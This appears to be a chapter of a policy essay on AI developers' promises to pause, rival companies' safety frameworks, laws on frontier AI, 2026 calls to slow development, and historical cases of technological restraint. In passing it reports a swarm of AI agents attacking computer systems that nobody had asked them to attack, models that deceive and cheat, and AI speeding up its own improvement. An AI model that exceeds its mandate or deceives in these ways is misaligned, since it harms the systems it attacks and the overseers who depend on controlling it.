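Clause IV is an if-then commitment. If tests show that a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must add stricter safeguards or wait until they are ready. This form is attractive because people can accept it without first agreeing on how large the risks are. For example, two executives may both think that halting a model would cost £1 billion. One puts the chance of having to halt at 1 per cent, so she expects the promise to cost £10 million on average. She would never agree to an unconditional pause, which would cost the full £1 billion to prevent a danger she doubts. The other puts the chance at 50 per cent and expects the promise to cost £500 million, but thinks any required halt would prevent something much worse. Both can sign the commitment while expecting future tests to prove the other wrong.

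The disagreement comes back over how to read the test results. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, described how this happened with biology. Its models passed most of the tests the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had arrived before the trial finished.

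An if-then commitment therefore also needs a rule for inconclusive results. In this case, Anthropic treated an unclear result as if the model had crossed the threshold, and it turned on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. This placed little burden on the company, because filtering what users could ask and what the model could answer proved feasible, and it kept selling the model.

If-then commitments also make continued development the default. Developers keep working until a test finds a problem, and then they usually add a safeguard that allows work to resume. The Statement on Superintelligence, discussed earlier with other legal presumptions, reverses this default and would prohibit development until there is evidence that it is safe. Someone who reads only safety frameworks will find a lot about the precautions that should accompany the next model, but very little about whether to build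 it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own safeguards. The company promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could build them but could not yet make them safe. It described in detail the levels it expected to reach soon and left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to know more by the time it reached them.

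From the start, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made an exception to its restrictions for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.2, from May 2025, had a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge publicly how risky AI had become and press the US government to regulate.

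A company can also change the safeguards it has promised to add, which makes the promise easier to keep. According to the version history in Anthropic (2026), version 2.2 narrowed the range of attackers that the level 3 security standard has to stop. The standard had previously excluded from its scope only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor. It took effect on 14 May 2025, the month the company first had to meet the standard.

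Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite that separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the stricter measures are now among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals that it will publicly grade itself on but that are not "hard commitments". Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances.

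Anthropic's policy no longer includes a general promise to pause. In Appendix A, the company instead commits to delay when it believes both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Having a model that calls for safeguards it can't yet provide would not be enough to trigger this commitment.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Before 2026 | Version 3 |
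|---|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of them, and the risk is significant | Pause | Delay |
| One of them has an equally dangerous model and weaker safeguards | It may lower its own requirements, if it admits the risk and lobbies for regulation | It may proceed |
| The evidence is unclear | Pause, because nothing has triggered the exception | It may proceed, because nothing has triggered the duty to delay |

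The two texts mostly agree when the facts are known. They differ in the last row, where the facts are unknown, which is probably the most common case because AI companies keep their unreleased models secret. Before 2026, anyone at Anthropic who wanted to go ahead had to show that a competitor was behaving dangerously, whereas now anyone who wants to wait has to show that Anthropic is in the lead. The same reversal of the burden of proof moved 60 of the 100 imaginary government departments from refusing AI agents to adopting them.

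However, version 3.1, of April 2026, states that Anthropic remains free to pause development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". The company says that this was already true of version 3.0 and that readers had asked for clearer language. The new policy therefore permits a pause in every row of the table but no longer requires one in the last row.

Whether a policy permits or requires a delay can affect who has to justify their position, even when the decision is the same. Anthropic makes this point in explaining why it wanted a policy in 2023. It hoped for "an internal forcing function" that would make safeguards a condition of launching models in a large and growing organisation. An engineer who asks for a delay has a stronger case if she can point to a rule than if she has to persuade her managers that a delay is appropriate in the circumstances.

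Later versions made smaller changes. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A doubling of progress could have meant either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast overall or that researchers become twice as productive, and Anthropic chose the first meaning. That threshold is probably harder to reach, because progress also depends on computing power and researchers' productivity could double without doubling the rate of progress. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest on the list that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December.

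### The case for the change

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting the policy: the ambiguous tests, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that no company could meet alone. For the third, it cited a report on model theft by RAND, an American research institute, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic argued that defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet would have undermined their purpose.

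A collective-action argument underlies this. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each build a frontier AI model, and each model has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent. If one company stops, giving up its whole business, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 per cent, a reduction of less than a fifth.

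If the company that stops is also the most careful, stopping achieves even less. If its risk is 0.5 per cent and each of the other four companies has a risk of 2 per cent, the total is 8.2 per cent if it continues and 7.8 per cent if it stops. Stopping would also remove the developer most likely to find out how to make the others safer. All five stopping together would remove the entire risk. Anthropic concluded that it should commit to the measures it could take alone and publish recommendations for what all developers should do together.

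The calculation assumes that the other four companies ignore what the first one does. Anthropic's own evidence suggests otherwise, since it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that governments in California, New York and Europe later wrote the idea into their rules. If one company's promise could lead others to make similar ones in 2023, then withdrawing part of it in 2026 could let others relax theirs. Each of the five companies can also make the same calculation and decide that its own share of the risk is too small to matter.

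The policy acknowledges that the situation it was rewritten for "has not yet arisen", though it looks likely. Anthropic had not yet needed a safeguard that it could not supply while others continued development, but it changed the rule because it expected to. Changing the rule early makes sense because a company that waits until the rule constrains it will look as if it is trying to escape. But it also means that the old promise was never tested in the hard case it was written for, so nobody can say whether Anthropic would have kept it.

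One of the three reasons was soon out of date. In February, Anthropic wrote that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed a White House accord that recommended outside evaluators for AI companies, and an incident hotline between the United States and China.

Some critics reject the strategy behind the policy, not only its new wording. Anthropic calls that strategy a "race to the top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and pushes its rivals to copy them. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic must also race towards superintelligence to do this, and so pulls its rivals along in both races. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the example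 they set justifies the acceleration. Amodei accepts part of the point, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but the two disagree about how much Anthropic's example improves safety.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about competitors

Other frameworks also allow companies to take their rivals into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment. It must also judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

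Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a looser condition. It says that Google's use of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt them too. It recommends the safeguards to the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them.

The clauses differ in what happens when a company can't see what its rivals are doing. OpenAI's exception applies only if a rival releases a system, which is a public event, so without a release OpenAI's safeguards stay in place. Google's clause has no such trigger or stated test. If adoption of safeguards elsewhere is patchy or unknown, the framework neither requires Google to keep its own nor specifies when it may drop them. On this point, Anthropic's policy has moved from a position like OpenAI's towards one like Google's.

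Clauses about continued development do not determine what a company will do. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow the development of a model called Astra because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Three months later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It did so under a policy that many people would have read as permission to continue development. However, the pause covers only general release, while Anthropic's earlier promise also covered training.

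### Does any law require a company to stop?

Voluntary promises would matter less if the law contained a stopping rule. Three sets of rules on frontier AI come closest.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. The law sets no level of risk at which development or release must stop, but a developer that breaks its published framework can face a civil penalty. A promise to pause would therefore be enforceable in California until the company removed it from the framework, which it can do if it publishes the change and its reasons. So a developer that changes "we will pause" to "we may pause" also reduces what the state can enforce.

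The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring companies to stop. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to continue developing or releasing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, restrict the model, keep it off the market or withdraw it. Uncertainty about whether the risks are acceptable counts against proceeding. As with the Seoul commitments, however, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding and empowers the European Commission to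 have a dangerous model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

Amodei treats the American laws as transparency measures. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that Anthropic supported them because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have missed those risks. He now wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

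That would only partly change the default. The government, rather than the company, would judge whether the risk was acceptable, but a company could still train any model it liked, and the government could act only after finding the risk unacceptable.

### The call to slow down

During the summer of 2026, people in the AI industry began to say openly that it might have to slow down. Anthropic said in June that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI had argued a day earlier that no single lab should decide the pace. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta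 among the signatories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the prevailing belief that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) dropped his earlier condition and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which made progress much faster from about that summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

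His plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

- each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once and alone;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law might stand in the way;
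- democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and offered evaluators similar access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right."

The essay is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can steer AI, because asking for a slower pace assumes that somebody can set it. Amodei also thinks the extra time would be well spent, because today's models can deceive and cheat, which gives researchers behaviour to study. He says that slowing down in 2023 to learn about such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he thinks, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

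He is much less open to the idea that AI might not be built. "Pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress," he writes, and a company that declined to build would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. He claims that somebody else will build AI if we don't. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from January, had described humanity's encounter with powerful AI as a rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable". The same essay called the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". Amodei did not apply the worry about self-fulfilling beliefs to the arrival of powerful AI, although a developer who tells governments that it is coming regardless may also help to bring it about.

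Amodei (2026) took a sharper position in November, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. These two claims need different evidence. Whether a pause is undesirable depends on AI's benefits and dangers and on who would gain from it, while whether it is feasible depends largely on whether rivals would comply and whether anyone could check. Amodei's third step also requires compliance and checking, because China would have to accept verifiable limits on speed. A slowdown may well be easier to agree on than a halt, since everyone keeps most of what they want, but it isn't obviously easier to verify. Inspectors can more readily see that a data centre is idle than that it is training models at an agreed rate.

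Amodei adds in parentheses that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise is also conditional and is much vaguer than the one the company gave up in February. Amodei names only "we" as the judge of whether the condition is met.

The November essay does propose moving some of this into law. Companies would face compulsory risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. A legal limit would answer the collective-action argument, because no company would have to slow down alone. Amodei also opposes letting a federal law override stricter state laws, and wants companies that comply to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

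Others distrust the source of the September essay. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya read it as a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the attack on commercial racing and writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", since regulation shapes what companies find profitable. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to go public.

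The suspicion that this proposal serves Anthropic's interests has some basis. If every company slows down by the same amount, the leading companies stay ahead, and Amodei presents this as an advantage when he says that companies need not lose their commercial lead under coordinated pacing. But the proposal could still be right. Giving outsiders broad access to the company is not an obvious way to gain market share, and a regulator with the power to block releases could block Anthropic's.

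The word "pace" narrows the choice more gently than "when, not if", but a reader who accepts it will still argue about how fast to develop AI instead of whether to. The essays resemble the invented ministry paper, which left only the date of full rollout to decide. Unlike that paper, and to their credit, they discuss the option of stopping. Amodei gives his reasons for rejecting it, so anyone who thinks that authoritarian states could be held back, or that the technology can't be made safe, knows which sentence to dispute.

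## When is "inevitable" a fair forecast?

Amodei forecasts that somebody else will build powerful AI if Anthropic doesn't. That forecast suits him, but it could still be right, and events in 2026 made it harder to dismiss.

Several companies can now build models close to the best. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55, and models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. The number of developers matters because a technology exists as soon as one of them builds it. Suppose ten companies could build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back for the next decade. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and with twenty companies it falls to 12 per cent.

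On 4 November, Moonshot published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far such models lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January at four months. The real gap may be longer, since companies keep some of their best models private. But nobody can recall weights that people around the world have copied, so "inevitable" is close to accurate for abilities that open models already have.

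The price of using AI models is also falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs £1 million today would cost about £77,000 in a year and £6,000 in two. The estimate supports claims about adoption more directly than claims about who will build the next system, because it doesn't cover the cost of developing a model. The five benchmarks in the full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), cover mathematics, science and games of skill, so the cost of deciding a benefit claim correctly may not fall as fast.

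The rewards for building are also very large. Karpf notes that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as arguing that the rewards were too great to trust any competitor to slow down.

This case is strong against restraint by one company at a time but weaker against joint restraint, because the calculation above treats the ten decisions as independent. A law, a treaty or a shortage of chips could hold back all ten together. If a single agreement binds them and has a 60 per cent chance of lasting the decade, the chance of restraint is 60 per cent, however many developers there are. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) distinguishes the two cases, describing pressure not to slow "unilaterally" and asking for the tools to slow together. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026)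 reports that on a single day around the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits.

The short 93-day lag of open-weight models is also weaker evidence than it looks. It measures how quickly followers reach a level that someone else has already shown to be possible. It doesn't show whether the followers would slow down too, or pass the leaders, if the leaders slowed down.

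### A forecast with a condition

In late 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecast when AI would be so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect this to happen in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

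Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI caused roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues therefore calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The new forecast depends heavily on METR's figure, which METR thought could be anything from 1.3 to 3. Still, several simpler methods that extrapolate recent trends also gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

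The condition changes what the forecast means. Lifland and colleagues think it is urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, so they plainly believe that somebody could. A reader who drops the condition will take their warning as a reason to give up. The condition is easily dropped. In the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts say that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", with no mention of what people do in the meantime.

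Some invented numbers show what is lost. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of such an AI by the end of 2027 at 70 per cent without a slowdown and 10 per cent with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30 per cent chance of happening. The overall probability is

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.52.

The 52 per cent figure may be what an investor who can only wait and see wants, but a government that could help bring about a slowdown needs the other two figures, because its decision could move the probability by up to 60 percentage points.

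Whether an outcome is inevitable depends partly on the reader. It is inevitable for a particular reader if its probability stays close to 100 per cent whatever she does. A small country with no frontier company may have almost no influence over whether the next generation of models is built, but it can influence whether AI agents are used in its benefit offices, because it runs those offices. The governments of the United States and China, acting together, could affect both outcomes.

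The word "substantial" is the weak point in Lifland and colleagues' condition. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models that same autumn. If 2027 ends without the predicted AI, the forecasters could argue that such pauses had added up to a slowdown, and critics could reply that the forecast had failed. A stated threshold, such as a halving of the computing power companies use for training, would prevent this dispute.

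### Restraint that held and restraint that failed

President Kennedy made a conditional forecast in March 1963. He feared that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and most observers believed that Israel had weapons too. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons. Because governments did try to stop the spread, nobody can say how many nuclear powers there would have been if they hadn't.

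Several things helped limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Making the material for a bomb requires large, expensive plants that are hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, inspectors visited civilian nuclear sites in countries that had agreed not to acquire the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted fewer nuclear powers, and many of their allies accepted a promise of protection instead of building their own weapons. But the same two countries went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

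Blinding lasers were a much easier case. Protocol IV of the CCW, adopted in 1995, bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Prototypes existed, and a Chinese company had put one on the market. The protocol has no inspections, yet no army has made these lasers a regular weapon. Armies gave up little, because a rifle stops a soldier at least as well and the protocol still allows lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and disabling sensors. Armies also had reason to protect their own soldiers' eyes.

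Human reproductive cloning has a similar explanation. After the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, dozens of countries banned it, and nobody has produced a verified human clone. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloned embryos, so anyone who tried the method on people could expect many failed pregnancies, and infertile couples had better treatments. The related taboo against creating gene-edited babies proved weaker. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, against the prevailing advice of his profession. Gene editing had become cheap, so one determined person could break the taboo.

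The ban on bombing from the air failed. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, or by similar new methods, for five years. They gave up almost nothing by agreeing, because nobody had yet flown an aeroplane. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France and Germany declined to join. An Italian airman dropped bombs on Libya in 1911, and both sides bombed cities in the First World War.

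Limits on submarine warfare failed even though the main naval powers had agreed to them. Under rules agreed in 1930 and confirmed in 1936, a submarine had to get a merchant ship's crew and passengers to safety before sinking the ship. Germany accepted the rules, but one of its submarines torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning on the day Britain entered the war in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. A submarine that surfaces to warn its target loses the surprise that makes it useful, and it has no room for passengers.

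| What governments tried to prevent | Value to those who broke the rule | Cost | Could others detect a breach? | Substitutes | Did restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | Low | Low | Use, but not possession | Guns, and lasers aimed at equipment | Yes |
| Human cloning | Low for nearly everyone | Moderate, with many failures | Only if someone talked | Fertility treatment | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
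| Spread of nuclear weapons | Very high | Very high | Often | An ally's protection | Mostly |
| Bombing from the air | High once aeroplanes improved | Falling | Easily | Few | No |
| Sinking merchant ships without warning | High | Low compared with a battle fleet | Easily | Surface ships, for a strong navy | No |

The value of what was banned seems to have mattered more than how easily violations could be detected. Everyone could see the bombs and the sunken ships, yet those bans failed, while the two bans that are hardest to check have held. Nuclear weapons are the exception, and limiting them took high costs, inspections and a substitute all at once.

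Frontier AI is mixed in these respects. Its expected value is enormous, and like the aeroplane it has so many peaceful uses that a complete ban would mean giving up a lot. But training the largest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are about as hard to hide as a uranium plant. The main difference from the nuclear case is that a finished model, unlike a bomb, can be copied in hours, so restraint would have to work before training, or at least before release. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

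Five cases can't establish a rule, and any longer list is distorted because people are more likely to remember technologies that spread than ones that didn't. If governments or scientists tried to hold back 100 technologies and 60 spread anyway, restraint worked in 40 per cent of cases. But if people remember all 60 and only 10 of the other 40, it appears to have worked in 10 cases out of 70, or 14 per cent. A list of successful treaties is biased the other way, because it will include bans on things that hardly anybody wanted, which make restraint look easier than it is.

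### Thinking about a slowdown

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts used a wider set of examples, including medical research, nuclear power and geoengineering, to argue that societies often hold back technologies that somebody wants. She was writing mainly for people who feared that AI might destroy humanity but thought slowing it down was hopeless. If you expect someone to build an AI that might do this, she wrote, you could try to build a safe one first, or you could try to prevent anyone from building it, at least while it remains unclear how dangerous it would be.

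Her sharpest point was that the same people took on extremely hard technical problems with enthusiasm but gave up on the political problem after much less thought. It was far from obvious to her that coordination was harder than designing a safe world-conquering machine before anybody else built a dangerous one. She also questioned whether AI was an arms race at all, since winning is worth little if the winner's own machine kills him. In the earlier game between two countries, this means a low payoff for building alone.

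Some readers replied that a pause could make things worse. If companies keep buying chips while they wait, they can train a far larger model as soon as the pause ends, and people will have less time to learn from the models in between. This objection is serious for a pause on training alone, but weaker for one that also limits chips. Others answered that safety research was short of good ideas and people more than time, and that companies could show a lot of restraint without halting anything. Another objection was that "slowing down AI" covered too many different actions to be judged as one.

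None of these replies depends on a slowdown being impossible, and forecasts of what is politically feasible can go out of date as fast as forecasts of AI. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. Endorsing a slower pace is much easier than keeping to one, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes in its headline. But a 2022 forecast that no leading company would ever ask for a slower pace would have been wrong by 2026.

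Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject inevitability for another reason. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that inventing new methods, turning them into products, and getting people and firms to use those products are separate steps, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen. They expect the economic and social effects to take decades, which leaves institutions time to shape them. They want policies that help society withstand shocks, and oppose drastic intervention because they think it would do great harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

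The acceleration that METR estimated in 2026 is evidence against a slow pace of invention. It is much weaker evidence about adoption by hospitals or tax offices, where training, liability and old computer systems can delay adoption even when the AI is nearly free. The two sides disagree most about whether the largest effects require wide adoption. An AI that automates research needs to be adopted only by the company that built it.

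A forecast of rapid AI progress is not in itself a claim that the outcome is inevitable. Lifland and colleagues expect extremely fast progress and want to stop or slow it, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects and advise against stopping. Neither position assumes that policy can't make a difference.

### Four tests

Unlike a presupposition, a forecast lets a reader find out whether it was wrong. To do that, the reader needs a date, a probability, the conditions under which the forecast holds, and some observation that would count against it.

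| Claim | Date | Probability | Condition | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "When, not if, agents take over routine casework" | None | Certainty, by implication | None | Nothing, since it could always happen later |
| Kennedy, 1963 | 1970 and 1975 | "May" | Efforts to prevent it fail | Few new nuclear powers despite that failure |
| Amodei, January 2026: a "turbulent and inevitable" rite of passage | Possibly one to two years, possibly much longer | None | None | Nothing at any particular time |
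| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Decades | Their median outcome, with no figures | AI remains a tool under human control | An economy transformed within a few years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | End of 2027 | "Likely" | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Leading companies in 2028 that still need their human researchers |

Amodei's essay shows how a careful writer can still fail the tests. He wrote that AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagined, and that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". These caveats are hard to reconcile with the word "inevitable", which readers are more likely to remember than the caveats.

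A claim can fail the tests and still be true. "People will go on using open-weight models", for example, has no date or probability but is almost certainly true. Readers also need a record of how the forecaster's earlier claims turned out, because a claim that passes the tests may still be unreliable, and a single result can't refute a forecast of 50 per cent.

The AI Futures Project has begun to check its forecasts against events. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published a detailed scenario with two endings, one in which the leading company races ahead and one in which it slows down. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's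 median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates hardly changed in August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, in the November forecast, the dates changed sharply. A minister who reads that forecast can infer from this history that the group corrects itself in public and that its next correction could be large.

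## Would different wording have changed the outcomes?

Sceptics about framing hold that powerful states and companies act on their interests, and that documents record the result. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued more generally in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own. On this view, Russia and the United States did not want binding rules on autonomous weapons, so no draft could have produced them. The broadcaster CNA likewise attributes the weak agreement of November 2026 to opposition from big arms producers.

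American votes on a related subject support the sceptics. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for a UN resolution on military uses of AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025. The new text set up a three-day meeting, but the larger change was that a new American president wanted dominance in AI. According to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, the American delegation called attempts to determine AI's future at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty". Better drafting would hardly have met that objection.

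Delegates in Geneva argued into the early hours before "elaborate" replaced "negotiate", which suggests that they thought the choice mattered. People often take such disputes as evidence that the wording had consequences, but the delegates might have argued just as long over a verb that changed nothing. A diplomat whose instructions forbid a word has to resist it whatever she thinks of it, and one more night of talks takes little extra effort for a delegation that has already flown in.

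The reply also confuses two ways a word can matter. "Negotiate" would have given the experts a different task, so a state that opposed a treaty had good reason to refuse the word. Sceptics can accept this, because the state would have been protecting an interest it already had. A framing effect would require the wording to change what someone wanted, and no public account of that night mentions a delegation whose aims changed in this way.

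### Evidence that could separate words from interests

A counterfactual is only useful if the alternative was possible. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so insisting on it would probably have left the conference with no mandate. Treaty supporters might then have started their own talks in 2027. If so, the weak verb mattered because it gave them a reason to stay in Geneva, an effect that critics of the wording don't usually have in mind.

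Researchers can check such stories by process tracing, which means following a decision step by step through drafts, instructions and interviews. What counts is how much more likely a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the wording changed a state's position and that it did not. She puts the chance of an all-night dispute at 90 per cent if it did and 60 per cent if it did not. Learning of the dispute raises her confidence that the wording mattered to

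0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60 per cent.

Now suppose she finds a memo in which a foreign ministry drops its objection after reading a new draft, and gives the wording as its reason. She might expect to find such a memo 30 per cent of the time if the wording mattered and 2 per cent if it did not. Starting again from even odds, the memo alone would raise her probability that the wording mattered to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.02), or about 94 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why one internal document can be stronger evidence than any number of reports about late nights. Governments usually keep such documents secret for decades.

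Randomised tests with officials would be quicker. Researchers could show one group a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument and another a mandate to "elaborate" one, then ask each official whether her government should accept it. Half of each group would also read that lawyers consider the two verbs equivalent. If the choice of verb made no difference to those officials' answers but did affect the others', the others were responding to what they thought the legal effect was. If it still made a difference among officials who had read the note, the wording itself affected their answers.

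Finding enough officials to test would be hard. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in support from 50 to 40 per cent, researchers need about 385 people for each wording, far more than the number of diplomats who follow these talks closely. Detecting a gap as large as the one Banuri and colleagues found among aid officials, 22 against 65 per cent, would take only about 17 people per wording. A test in Geneva could rule out a huge effect but would probably miss a modest one. It would also measure what officials personally advise, which a minister can overrule.

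### The same subject in the General Assembly

Researchers can compare forums without secret papers. Since 2023, states have also taken up autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Every member state sits on the Assembly's First Committee, which votes on disarmament texts in the autumn. The full Assembly then votes on them again, usually in December.

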